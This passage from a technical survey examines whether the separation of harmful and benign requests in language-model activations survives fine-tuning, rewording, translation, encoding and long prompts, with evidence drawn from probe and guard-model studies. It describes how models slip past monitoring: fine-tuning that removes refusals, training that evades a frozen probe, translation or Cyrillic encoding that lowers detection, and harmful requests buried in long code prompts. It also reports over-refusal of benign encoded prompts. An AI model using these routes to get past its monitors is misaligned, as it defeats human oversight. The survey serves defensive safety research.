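The later safety fine-tuning should also be identical, including the replies used for training. López-Ávila and colleagues cut false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% by replacing another source's replies with checked replies from the model itself. Each loss should get the same amount of hyperparameter tuning, using prompts outside the test set. With ten random seeds each, the six combinations would need 60 runs. At about 25 minutes per run, as in Lu and colleagues' work, that is 25 hours per model, plus the tuning.

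The test should use groups of four matched-word prompts, like the ones about business contacts and anthrax. Each group and all its rewordings should go entirely into either the training data or the test data, a rule HaloGuard follows for its pairs. Researchers should compare false refusal rates when the model refuses the same share of harmful requests under each loss, because otherwise a loss might look better just by making the model more permissive. The image results suggest that the losses differ by only about two points. If the false refusal rate is near 10%, detecting a difference that small would take at least 1,700 benign test prompts.

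If cross-entropy matches Circle loss when both are trained on the mirrored pairs, and both do better than when trained on the unrelated lookalikes, the gain comes from the examples. If Circle loss does better than cross-entropy on both training sets, the loss also contributes. If Circle loss does better only on the mirrored pairs, the loss helps when the examples are close enough to need a margin. Repeating the runs with a tenth of the labels flipped would test whether wrong labels harm margin losses more than cross-entropy, as the strength with which margin losses push examples apart suggests.

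## Does the separation survive further fine-tuning?

In open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, a probe fitted before fine-tuning usually still ranks harmful requests above benign ones afterwards. But its old threshold often stops working, and the model may stop refusing harmful requests. These results concern separation the models already had without a margin loss. None of the studies described here measures whether the extra separation created by a margin loss survives later fine-tuning, and the closest evidence suggests it may not.

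### Four things that can happen to two clusters

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Harmful requests cluster around (2, 0) and benign ones around (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A probe labels a request harmful if the first number is above 0. The model's later layers use the same rule to decide whether to refuse.

Further fine-tuning can shift both clusters together, rotate the direction that separates them, merge them, or leave them in place while changing the later layers.

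| Change | Harmful average | Benign average | AUROC, old probe | Accuracy, old threshold | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0.998 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Shift | (−2, 0) | (−6, 0) | 0.998 | 51% | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0.50 | 50% | 0.998 |
| Merger | (0.25, 0) | (−0.25, 0) | 0.64 | 60% | 0.64 |
| Later layers only | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0.998 | 98% | 0.998 |

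After the shift, the old probe labels nearly all harmful requests benign, but moving its threshold to −4 repairs it completely. After the rotation, the first number carries no information about harm, so the developer needs a new probe that uses the second. Smaller rotations do much less damage, and at 45 degrees the old probe's AUROC is still 0.977. After the merger, no linear probe works well.

In the last case, suppose fine-tuning changes the later layers so that the model refuses only if the first number is above 5. It then refuses 0.1% of harmful requests instead of 98%, although no activation at this layer has changed. The old probe still works, so a developer could use it to block requests that the model no longer refuses.

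### Old probes keep the order but lose the threshold

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* provides the clearest evidence of a shift. The study fitted linear probes at four depths in six chat models, then fine-tuned each model on harmful examples until it refused almost nothing. The study then applied the original probes, without refitting them, to the fine-tuned models' activations on the same prompts. With three training runs per model, this gave 72 measurements.

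The old probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. But their accuracy at the old threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure, was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 cases, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy tended to be lower where the scores had moved farther, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

These AUROCs are somewhat inflated because the probes were tested on the same prompts they were fitted on. When the study repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with separate prompts for fitting and testing, the old probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.824 to 0.942.

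A developer can partly repair the threshold without harmful examples. The study ran 100 benign prompts through the damaged Llama and set the new threshold so that 5% of them scored above it. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and benign prompts) rose from 60.2% to 71.3% on new prompts. The gain varied by layer and was not clearly above zero at the shallowest.

Resetting the threshold doesn't always help. In the study, doing so for a model fine-tuned on harmless data lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 points. A few labelled harmful prompts would help a developer check whether the old threshold has failed before replacing it.

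### Most of the surviving separation predates safety training

A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846 on the prompts used for the 72 measurements. The old probes scored above 0.846 in 67 of the 72, so they were usually detecting more than vocabulary, though sometimes not much more. The comparison was fairly strict because the harmful and benign prompts came from the same collection. When the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the benign ones from Alpaca, a word-count classifier reached 0.992.

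The study also fitted new probes to three base models, which had never had safety training. The probes' AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions of the same models. At any given layer, safety training added only 0.026 to 0.043 to the AUROC.

Most of the separation that survives comes from pretraining. A model may need to distinguish a threat from a technical question to predict the text that follows, so later training is less likely to erase the difference. Predicting text doesn't require the extra distance that a short contrastive stage adds to support refusals, so the survival of the original separation is only weak evidence that this extra distance would survive too.

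### Do the other studies disagree?

Two studies report that fine-tuning weakens or destroys the separation. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the separation fell across most layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports complete collapse in one of three guard models fine-tuned on everyday instructions. By contrast, *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct still separated harmful from harmless prompts after benign fine-tuning but had become more compliant.

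| Study | Models | Further training | Measure of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Mainly Llama-2-7B-Chat | Everyday instructions, with and without harmful examples | Distance between averages, relative to spread |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three guard models, 2 to 8 billion parameters | 2,000 everyday instructions | Distance between averages, relative to spread |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Everyday instructions | Two-dimensional plots |
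| *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* | Six chat models, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Harmful examples | AUROC and accuracy of the old probe |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how separation is measured. Tan and colleagues average each text's activations over its tokens, then compute a ratio like Chen and colleagues' separation ratio but without squaring the distances. This ratio can fall without any loss of information about harm. In the numerical example, increasing the standard deviation of the second number from 1 to 10 lowers the ratio from 3.2 to 0.5, but a probe that uses the first number performs exactly as well as before.

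Fine-tuning may have partly merged the two classes in Llama 2. In Tan and colleagues' plots of layer 26, it moved the classes closer together and scattered the harmful activations more widely. The plots don't show how well a new probe would separate them.

Tan and colleagues also report a fall in what they call semantic separability. They measure it by generating text directly from each layer's activations and counting how often the text contains a refusal. This measures behaviour, not whether the activations still distinguish the requests.

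The type of training data strongly affected behaviour. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on everyday instructions alone, its harmfulness score was 3.1 out of 100. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the score was 40.4, and the separation ratio also fell further. But harmful data can't by itself explain the disagreement between studies, because the old probes kept most of their ranking ability after the six chat models were fine-tuned on only harmful examples.

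The guard models gave three different results. The table shows values before and after fine-tuning.

| Guard model | Refusals of harmful prompts | Distance between averages | Distance relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85% → 0% | 12.19 → 0.00 | 0.68 → 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% → 15% | 12.34 → 9.97 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% → 5% | 11.03 → 7.94 | 0.97 → 1.01 |

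Granite Guardian's apparent collapse may be a numerical failure in one training run. The distance between averages was zero, and the average cosine similarity between its activations before and after fine-tuning was also 0.00. If all prompts had only merged into one vector, the distance would be zero, but that vector would probably still have some similarity to the original activations. A layer that output only zeros would produce all of these values. Repeating the run would help show whether the collapse was a numerical failure.

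Hossain and colleagues conclude that the distance relative to spread predicts safety behaviour better than the amount of movement does. But in two of their three models, this relative distance and refusals changed in opposite directions. They measured refusals on only 20 prompts, so Llama Guard's apparent improvement was a change from one refusal to three. Refusals are also an odd measure for guard models, which normally output a label such as "safe" or "unsafe".

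Zhang and colleagues took their harmful and everyday prompts from different collections, and word counts alone could probably tell the two apart. Their results are therefore weaker evidence that the separation survives further fine-tuning than the results from the old probes.

Their measurements of direction are more informative. They computed one direction from the difference between harmless and harmful prompts, and another from the difference between complying and refusing replies. After benign fine-tuning, activations for harmful prompts moved only slightly towards the harmless side but much farther towards compliance. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the middle layers, so a model can become more compliant without losing the distinction between the prompts. This agrees with the probe results in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under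 Benign Fine-Tuning*.

The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The distance between classes can shrink relative to their spread while a probe still mostly ranks requests from one class above those from the other, and refusals can fall in either case. If Granite Guardian's collapse is real, guard models may be an exception. Hossain and colleagues suggest that these models concentrate safety information in fewer directions, which would make them more fragile, but three models are too few to test that idea.

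### Freezing the layers protects the probe, not the refusals

Lu and colleagues' contrastive stage changes only the layers up to layer 13 or 15. A developer might therefore try to protect the separation by freezing those layers during later fine-tuning, which would keep the activations at that depth exactly the same.

Refusals could still disappear. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. The model then refused at most 1% of harmful prompts, compared with 92 to 96% before fine-tuning. The other five models also refused almost nothing, although Llama Guard classified fewer of their replies as unsafe than after fine-tuning with no layers frozen.

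To locate the damage, the study replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the original model, both for the prompt and for each word of the reply. After unrestricted fine-tuning, replacing the activations at layer 15 restored most refusals. After fine-tuning with the first 18 layers frozen, the replacement had to be made at layer 27 or 28. Fine-tuning had stopped the refusals in a different way, by changing layers that weren't frozen.

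Freezing worked better against small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples in the training data, Llama still refused 91 to 96% of harmful prompts if the layers were frozen, but at most 5% if they weren't. Freezing can therefore help a company that accidentally includes a few harmful examples in its training data, but it won't stop someone who deliberately supplies a hundred.

Freezing also helps with monitoring, because a probe at a frozen layer gives each prompt the same score before and after fine-tuning. Its AUROC and threshold therefore stay the same, and a developer could keep using it as a filter even if the model's own refusals became unreliable.

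### Refitting the probe as the model changes

If the layers have to change, the developer can refit the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this in an unusually demanding setting, where the probe itself supplied the training signal. The study started with Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B whose refusals had been removed, both of which readily answered harmful requests.

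At each step, the model wrote replies and a probe scored the activation $h_t$ at every token of them. A score $z(h_t)$ above 0 meant "harmful". With a single probe, the loss for a token was

$$L_t=\max\big(0,\;1+z(h_t)\big).$$

The loss is zero when the score is −1 or lower, which makes it a margin loss with a margin of 1 beyond the probe's boundary. A second term limited how much the model's word probabilities could change on ordinary text.

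When the probe was frozen, training shifted the activations for harmful and benign replies together until both were on the benign side of the probe's boundary. The loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. New probes could still tell the two kinds of reply apart, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training. This is the same shift as in the numerical example, but here the training objective caused it.

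Updating the probe after every training step gave much better results. With a single linear probe, harmfulness on a separate set of direct requests fell from 0.73 to 0.06 in Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.22 in Llama. Each update reused the same labelled texts, so it needed new activations but no new labels. Many of the safer replies were incoherent or changed the subject, and the models rarely refused outright.

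During training, the updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees. The old direction may still have carried some information. If two numbers in an activation both indicate harm, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second can both work, even though they are perpendicular. The model was also being trained against the current probe, which pushes the direction to change in a way that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. The rotation is therefore poor evidence of how quickly a probe becomes outdated in normal use.

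### Keeping the geometry in place

Other methods try to prevent the change. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave the model's weights frozen and adapt it to a new task by learning small edits to its activations. Before training, they find a few directions in the original model that control refusal. They then penalise the part of each edit that lies along those directions:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\big\|P(\tilde h-h)\big\|^2.$$

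Here $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the activations before and after the edit, and $P$ keeps only the part of their difference that lies along the refusal directions. The loss averages the penalty over the edited tokens and sums it over layers. It doesn't penalize edits in other directions, so the model can still learn the task. Chen and colleagues' GOAL uses a similar idea but removes part of the weight update completely.

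After ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 34 to 39% of the time on three sets of harmful prompts. With RefusalGuard, they succeeded 3.5 to 5% of the time, and accuracy on the mathematics problems was 79.3%, compared with 81.0% under ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on medical questions and on general instructions gave similar results.

This comparison changes the training method as well as the penalty, because ordinary fine-tuning updates weights while RefusalGuard edits activations. Varying $\lambda$ isolates the effect of the penalty. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 cut the attack success rate from 41% to 12% and lowered the general ability score from 0.781 to 0.772.

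The refusal directions also rotated less with the penalty. Asif and Amiri compute drift as 1 minus the average cosine of the angles between the old and new sets of directions. Drift was 0.31 without the penalty and 0.11 with it, which correspond to rotations of about 46 and 27 degrees if all the angles are equal. Refusal directions can therefore rotate substantially even when the training signal doesn't come from a probe.

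The size of RefusalGuard's benefit is uncertain because some of the safety results are hard to reconcile. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama with RefusalGuard refused 99% of AdvBench prompts, yet 21% of its replies received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. Either many replies began with a refusal and then gave a harmful answer, or one of the automatic scores is unreliable.

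Asif and Amiri tested harmful prompts and general ability, but not requests that only seem harmful. Holding the refusal directions in place could preserve a model's wrong refusals along with its correct ones.

Hossain and colleagues apply a similar penalty to 32 directions in each of several layers of a guard model. They weight each direction by how strongly the activations vary along it, and strengthen the penalty when it and the task push the model's parameters in opposite directions. In WildGuard, the attack success rate was 9.2% before fine-tuning, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% with the penalty. They don't report false alarms on benign prompts, so the guard may have improved partly by flagging more prompts overall, including benign ones.

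Tan and colleagues instead repair the model after fine-tuning, when a developer compresses it by storing its numbers with less precision. They adjust the compression settings so that an old probe classifies activations for harmful prompts as harmful, while activations for benign prompts stay close to where they were. In Llama 2, this lowered the harmfulness score from 40.4 to 7.9, while accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell by less than a point.

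A frozen probe worked here, although training easily evaded one in Mistral and Llama 3. This may be because the compression settings offer much less freedom than the model's weights, leaving fewer ways to satisfy the probe without changing behaviour. The two methods also push in opposite directions. Tan and colleagues make harmful prompts look more harmful to the later layers, which may trigger refusals the model can still give.

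Zhang and colleagues intervene earlier still, by filtering the training data. They score each benign example by how far it would push the model in the direction of compliance, and remove the highest-scoring examples. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to do the most damage.

### Does separation from a margin loss last?

Lu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test, because safety fine-tuning followed the Circle-loss stage. Compliance rose, so some effect of the first stage lasted through about 20 minutes of further training, but the activations may no longer have been far apart. The separation may have mattered only at the start of the second stage, when the model was learning its first refusals.

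*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* includes a harsher test of safety produced by a margin loss. Four versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained against updated probes, all lost their safety after further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one version and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another. The standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its original safety training, had a harmfulness score of only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

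The study suggests that the probe training was a small update to a model whose refusals had been removed, and that further training overrode it. If so, further training might also override a brief contrastive stage. But the evidence is indirect, because the loss pushed replies across a probe's boundary instead of pushing harmful and benign requests apart, and the study measured harmful answers after the fine-tuning, not distances between activations.

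The margin itself may also matter little. In the study, replacing the margin loss with cross-entropy gave nearly the same balance between safety and general ability. This comparison preceded the further fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether one loss produces more durable safety than the other.

Asif and Amiri report a more encouraging result for defences that reshape activations. With ten harmful training examples, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 69 to 75% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 22 to 27% with circuit breakers and 11 to 15% with RepBend. However, the paper presents both defences as alternative ways of adapting the model, and it is unclear whether the defence training came before the training on harmful examples. If it did, the result would be evidence that these defences survive further fine-tuning.

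Two classes can't overlap if every activation moves less than half the gap between their closest points, so a wider gap leaves more room for movement. But fine-tuning can move activations much farther. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the average movement along the safety directions was 17.2 in WildGuard, where the class averages had been 11.0 apart, and 46.0 in Llama Guard, where they had been 12.3 apart. The classes stayed apart because they moved largely together. A wide gap doesn't guarantee that they will, so its size may matter less than how the later training data moves each class.

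Researchers could test this directly with little compute by training one copy of a model with Circle loss and another with cross-entropy on the same labelled requests, then fine-tuning both on a few thousand everyday instructions. They would measure the old probe's AUROC and accuracy, a new probe's AUROC, the distance between the classes relative to their spread, and the refusal rates before and after that fine-tuning. The test requests should include new seemingly harmful ones, because the existing fine-tuning studies mostly compare harmful prompts with benign ones that are easier to tell apart from them.

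## Does the separation survive paraphrase, translation and changes of format?

Rewording a request, translating it or placing it inside a document of any length often weakens the separation between harmful and benign text. People usually make these changes without trying to fool a detector. A contrastive loss can limit this weakening if its positive pairs contain the same kinds of change. None of the studies described here retested DCR or the triplet defence on reworded requests of both classes, and Simko and colleagues translated only harmful text. The evidence comes instead from guard models, probes and ordinary chat models, most with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

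### Pairing two versions of one request

The choice of positives determines what a network learns to ignore, as Hadsell and colleagues showed by pairing handwritten digits with shifted copies of themselves. A developer can likewise pair two wordings of the same request. To bring their vectors together, the network has to reduce the influence of the wording, but it can keep what the two share, including the purpose. Negatives are still necessary to prevent collapse.

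DCR pairs any two harmful prompts, so its network also learns to ignore their subject. Training on pairs teaches a network to ignore only the kinds of differences that appear within those pairs. For example, training on English paraphrases does not train it to treat a Korean translation the same way.

### One safety case in several formats

Pham and colleagues applied this idea to formats. Their guard model, UniGuard, starts from Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. They had a language model write additional versions of their 1,000 safety cases as conversations, logs of an AI agent using tools, and logs of several agents working together. A leak of private data might appear as a user's request in one version and as a tool call in another. Agent logs make up 71% of the 8,482 resulting examples.

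UniGuard combines the last layer's activations into one vector, using a weighted average whose weights it learns. A linear classifier labels that vector, and a small extra network turns it into 256 numbers for the contrastive loss. The full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{ctr}} + L_{\text{cal}}.$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is cross-entropy on the labels. $L_{\text{ctr}}$ is Khosla and colleagues' supervised contrastive loss with a narrower set of positives. If $s_i$ is the case that example $i$ came from and $y_i$ is its label, the positives are

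$$P(i)=\{\,j\neq i:\; s_j=s_i \text{ and } y_j=y_i\,\}.$$

Everything else in the batch is a negative, including other unsafe cases. The last term compares the guard's confidence in its own verdict, $c_i$, with the average probability $r_i$ that it gives the correct label on other versions of the case. Averaged over examples, it is

$$L_{\text{cal}} = 0.2\,\max(0,\,c_i-r_i-0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\,r_i-c_i-0.05)^2,$$

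so overconfidence costs twice as much as underconfidence.

Each batch holds 16 pairs, so an anchor has one positive and 30 negatives. Suppose the anchor is a prompt asking for a customer's private data. Its similarity is 0.60 to its positive, an agent log of the same leak, and 0.80 to one of its negatives, a prompt asking for a phishing email. At UniGuard's temperature of 0.07, these two examples alone give a loss of $\log(1+e^{0.20/0.07})$, or 2.91. Training lowers the loss by raising the anchor's similarity to the log relative to the phishing prompt, so that sharing a case counts for more than sharing a format. If all unsafe examples were positives, training would also move the phishing prompt closer to the anchor.

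The table gives F1 scores on three test collections. ATBench contains agent logs in a layout that did not appear in training, and the other two add a written policy that defines what counts as a violation.

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| New data, cross-entropy only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
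| Contrastive term added | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Calibration term also added (UniGuard) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

The total gain is 45.12 points, most of it from the new data. Pham and colleagues credit the contrastive term with 20.5 points rather than 13.5 because they removed it but kept the calibration term, which lowers F1 considerably when used without the contrastive term.

Most of UniGuard's training data consists of agent logs, so the "unseen formats" in the tests are less unfamiliar to it than the phrase suggests. Leaving the single-agent logs out of training lowered F1 by about four points on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench. Leaving out the prompts, the responses or the conversations changed no score by more than 0.4. No version left out both kinds of agent log, so it is unclear how well the method handles a kind of format absent from its training data.

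F1 also doesn't count the safe cases a guard correctly passes. If half the cases in a test are unsafe, a guard that flags everything scores 66.7, about what UniGuard scores on ATBench. The original guard scored 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench, probably because it flagged hardly any of the violations. Part of the gain could therefore come from flagging more of everything, and ruling this out would require false alarm rates.

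Pham and colleagues examined the vectors more directly with a retrieval test on examples from 100 cases kept out of training. They measured how often an example's nearest vector in a different format belonged to the same case. This happened 3% of the time in the original guard, 27% after training without the contrastive term and 40% in UniGuard. The contrastive loss therefore brings versions of a case closer together, at least when the same generator wrote them.

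### Why one prototype per class did worst

Pham and colleagues also replaced the contrastive term with other losses, keeping cross-entropy and the training data. The table again gives F1 scores.

| Added loss | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | 68.9 | 64.7 | 73.8 | 69.1 |
| Supervised contrastive | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| Consistency | 66.4 | 64.4 | 74.3 | 68.4 |
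| One prototype per case | 62.2 | 62.3 | 72.4 | 65.6 |
| One prototype per class | 49.0 | 46.0 | 53.8 | 49.6 |

The top three averages are within 0.8 points of each other, which is too close to rank them. This fits the view that the gain comes mostly from knowing which versions belong together.

Training with one prototype per class did worse than training with cross-entropy alone, and on DynaBench it did worse than the original guard. Pham and colleagues argue that a single average is too coarse for unsafe cases, which differ in their harms, tools and policies. Like any loss that gathers two classes at opposite points, this one removes the details of each case from the vectors. A guard needs those details when a new policy decides the label, and the loss did the most damage on DynaBench, where each example comes with its own policy. DCR also treats all prompts with the same label as positives,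 so it might have the same problem if a developer changed the policy.

### Rewording

Guard models without such training can change their classification when only the wording changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters on responses rather than requests. A small language model responded to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset, and then paraphrased its responses. Each guard gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.

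Paraphrasing caused the guards to miss harmful responses far more often than it caused false alarms. Of the responses originally scored 0.25 or less, which means the guard confidently classified them as unsafe, 36 to 75% (depending on the guard) had at least one paraphrase that crossed the threshold to "safe". Of those originally scored 0.75 or more, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that crossed to "unsafe".

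The high percentages should be read with caution. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that the guards rated few responses as confidently unsafe. The measure also grows with the number of paraphrases. If each of ten has an independent 5% chance of crossing, at least one will cross about 40% of the time. Some paraphrases also change the meaning. "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90, but only the first would keep everyone out, so the different scores may be justified.

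Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all paraphrases of a response the same target score. With the average of the original scores as the target, verdicts changed least often between paraphrases, but the guards increasingly labelled responses safe and became less accurate. This resembles the collapse of a contrastive loss without negatives, because a guard can be perfectly consistent by always giving the same answer.

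The proposed solution is a target that depends on how the scores are spread. For example, if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of their scores. Choosing targets this way reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45 to 81%. Accuracy on another dataset rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points in five guards and barely changed in the sixth.

Consistency training had mixed results on styles it didn't include, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. All six guards flipped confidently unsafe responses to "safe" less often, but three flipped confidently safe ones to "unsafe" more often. In the larger Granite Guardian, the rate of these false alarms rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

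Probes may be sensitive to wording simply because they learn surface patterns. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious input learn trigger words and the typical form of instructions, and that classifiers using simple counts of word sequences perform comparably.

A developer can at least control the last words before the probe reads the activation. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended the same short instruction to every request, applied the probe at the end of the instruction, and tested it on datasets excluded from training. An instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign raised average AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B. Asking for a meaningless label, "A" or "B", worked about as well. But an instruction to read the message carefully lowered AUROC on one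 dataset from 0.83 to 0.63, so text that carries no information about the request can strongly affect the probe. The test datasets contained different requests, not rewordings of the same ones, so this is only indirect evidence about paraphrase.

### Translation

Translation can bring harmful and harmless requests closer together in a model's activations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated prompts from English into 13 other languages. The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages, but harmful and harmless prompts were often less separated in the other languages than in English. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

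*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three languages with little training data and measured the separation in Qwen2.5-14B by silhouette score, which is higher when the separation is better.

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
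| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

The model answered more harmful prompts in the languages where the classes were less separate, but a pattern across five languages doesn't establish that one causes the other. A probe could still be accurate where the silhouette score is low. The harmless prompts were everyday tasks from Alpaca, which are easier to distinguish from harmful prompts than seemingly harmful requests are.

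*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) used sentence encoders to score each prompt by its highest cosine similarity to any of 13,811 harmful English prompts. Translating both the safe and unsafe test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic lowered AUROC on a collection of standard attack templates from 0.993 in English to between 0.847 and 0.884. On JailbreakBench, whose benign prompts resemble its harmful ones, AUROC was poor in every language, at 0.618 in English and 0.660 to 0.703 in translation.

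On another collection, the detector caught 98% of unsafe prompts in English and flagged 80% of safe ones. After an open model translated the prompts into Arabic, the detector caught 70% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 29% of the safe ones. A fixed threshold would produce this pattern if translation made every prompt less similar to the English examples. A test needs both harmful and benign prompts to reveal the pattern, because the 28-point drop in detection came with a 51-point drop in false positives. Also measuring distance to benign examples, as Hua and colleagues do, might cancel part of the shift, because a translated prompt moves away from both sets.

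*HaloGuard 1.0* describes the opposite error, in which non-Latin script alone raises a guard's unsafe score. Its developers designed their multilingual training data to remove this shortcut. Multilingual training can also carry over to new languages. *CREST* (2025) reports that its guard scored nearly as well on low-resource languages absent from training as on those it had trained on.

### Encoded prompts need benign controls

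A high refusal rate on disguised harmful prompts may only mean that the model refuses anything in that disguise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested this with JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign prompts on the same themes. They replaced some Latin letters with similar-looking Cyrillic ones and placed each prompt in a template announcing the encoding. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

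| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, benign | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refused encoded harmful and benign prompts at the same rate, while Qwen refused the harmful ones 61 percentage points more often. Testing only harmful prompts would miss this difference, because the four models look almost equally safe on those. Refusing all encoded text may be sensible, since few people have an innocent reason to send it, but it doesn't show that a model can recognise harm in encoded text.

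The template alone sometimes caused refusals. When Zhang and colleagues put plain text in the same template, Llama's refusals of benign prompts rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's rose only from 11% to 12%. The effect also varies with the encoding. With bold mathematical letters, Llama refused harmful prompts 18 percentage points more often than benign ones.

Testing only harmful prompts can hide an improvement. Over the three stages of Tülu 3's post-training, refusals of encoded harmful prompts fell from 99% to 94%, which could be chance. Refusals of encoded benign prompts fell from 79% to 48%, so the model had become much better at treating the two differently. These figures measure replies, and a model that refuses everything might still separate the two classes in its activations.

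### A short request in a very long prompt

A probe can fail just because a prompt is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then inserted harmful requests into prompts filled with code. The ordinary long prompts used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent.

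| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Attention, best window of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and can give suspicious ones more weight. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. They have 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 200 tokens, but only 0.3% in one of 900,000. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but any of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long prompt can then cause a false alarm. A compromise is to average within short windows and take the highest result, which worked when the probe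 was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

The false alarm rates for long prompts were measured on ordinary coding requests. Among short prompts, the window probe flagged 6.7% of benign cybersecurity questions, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach, compared with 0.7% of ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues did not place benign cybersecurity questions inside long prompts, where the rate could be higher.

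UniGuard combines tokens with the same kind of weighted average as the attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks. Its training examples average 711 tokens, with a limit of 16,000, so its success with new formats is not evidence that it would find one harmful sentence in a large body of code. A developer could add training pairs that match a short request with the same request inside a long document, along with benign lookalikes in equally long documents, but training on these longer prompts would take more compute.

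## Does the separation survive deliberate attack?

No published test shows that the separation survives deliberate attack. An attacker looks for one wording that the model or detector gets wrong, so the average distance between harmful and seemingly harmful requests matters less than the easiest rewording that gets a harmful request across the boundary. In image retrieval, where researchers have studied this problem for years, barely visible changes to a photograph made models trained with metric learning fail almost completely. Two recent defences for language models work well against prompts written without knowledge of them. Only one has been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence, and that attacker often succeeded.

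### Distance has to be divided by sensitivity

Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into an activation $f(x)$. A number $L$ limits the model's sensitivity if, for any two inputs,

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|.$$

The model's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest number such that an input change of size $d$ moves the activation by at most $Ld$. If the activation is at a distance $M$ from the boundary between "harmful" and "benign", no input change smaller than $M/L$ can move it across.

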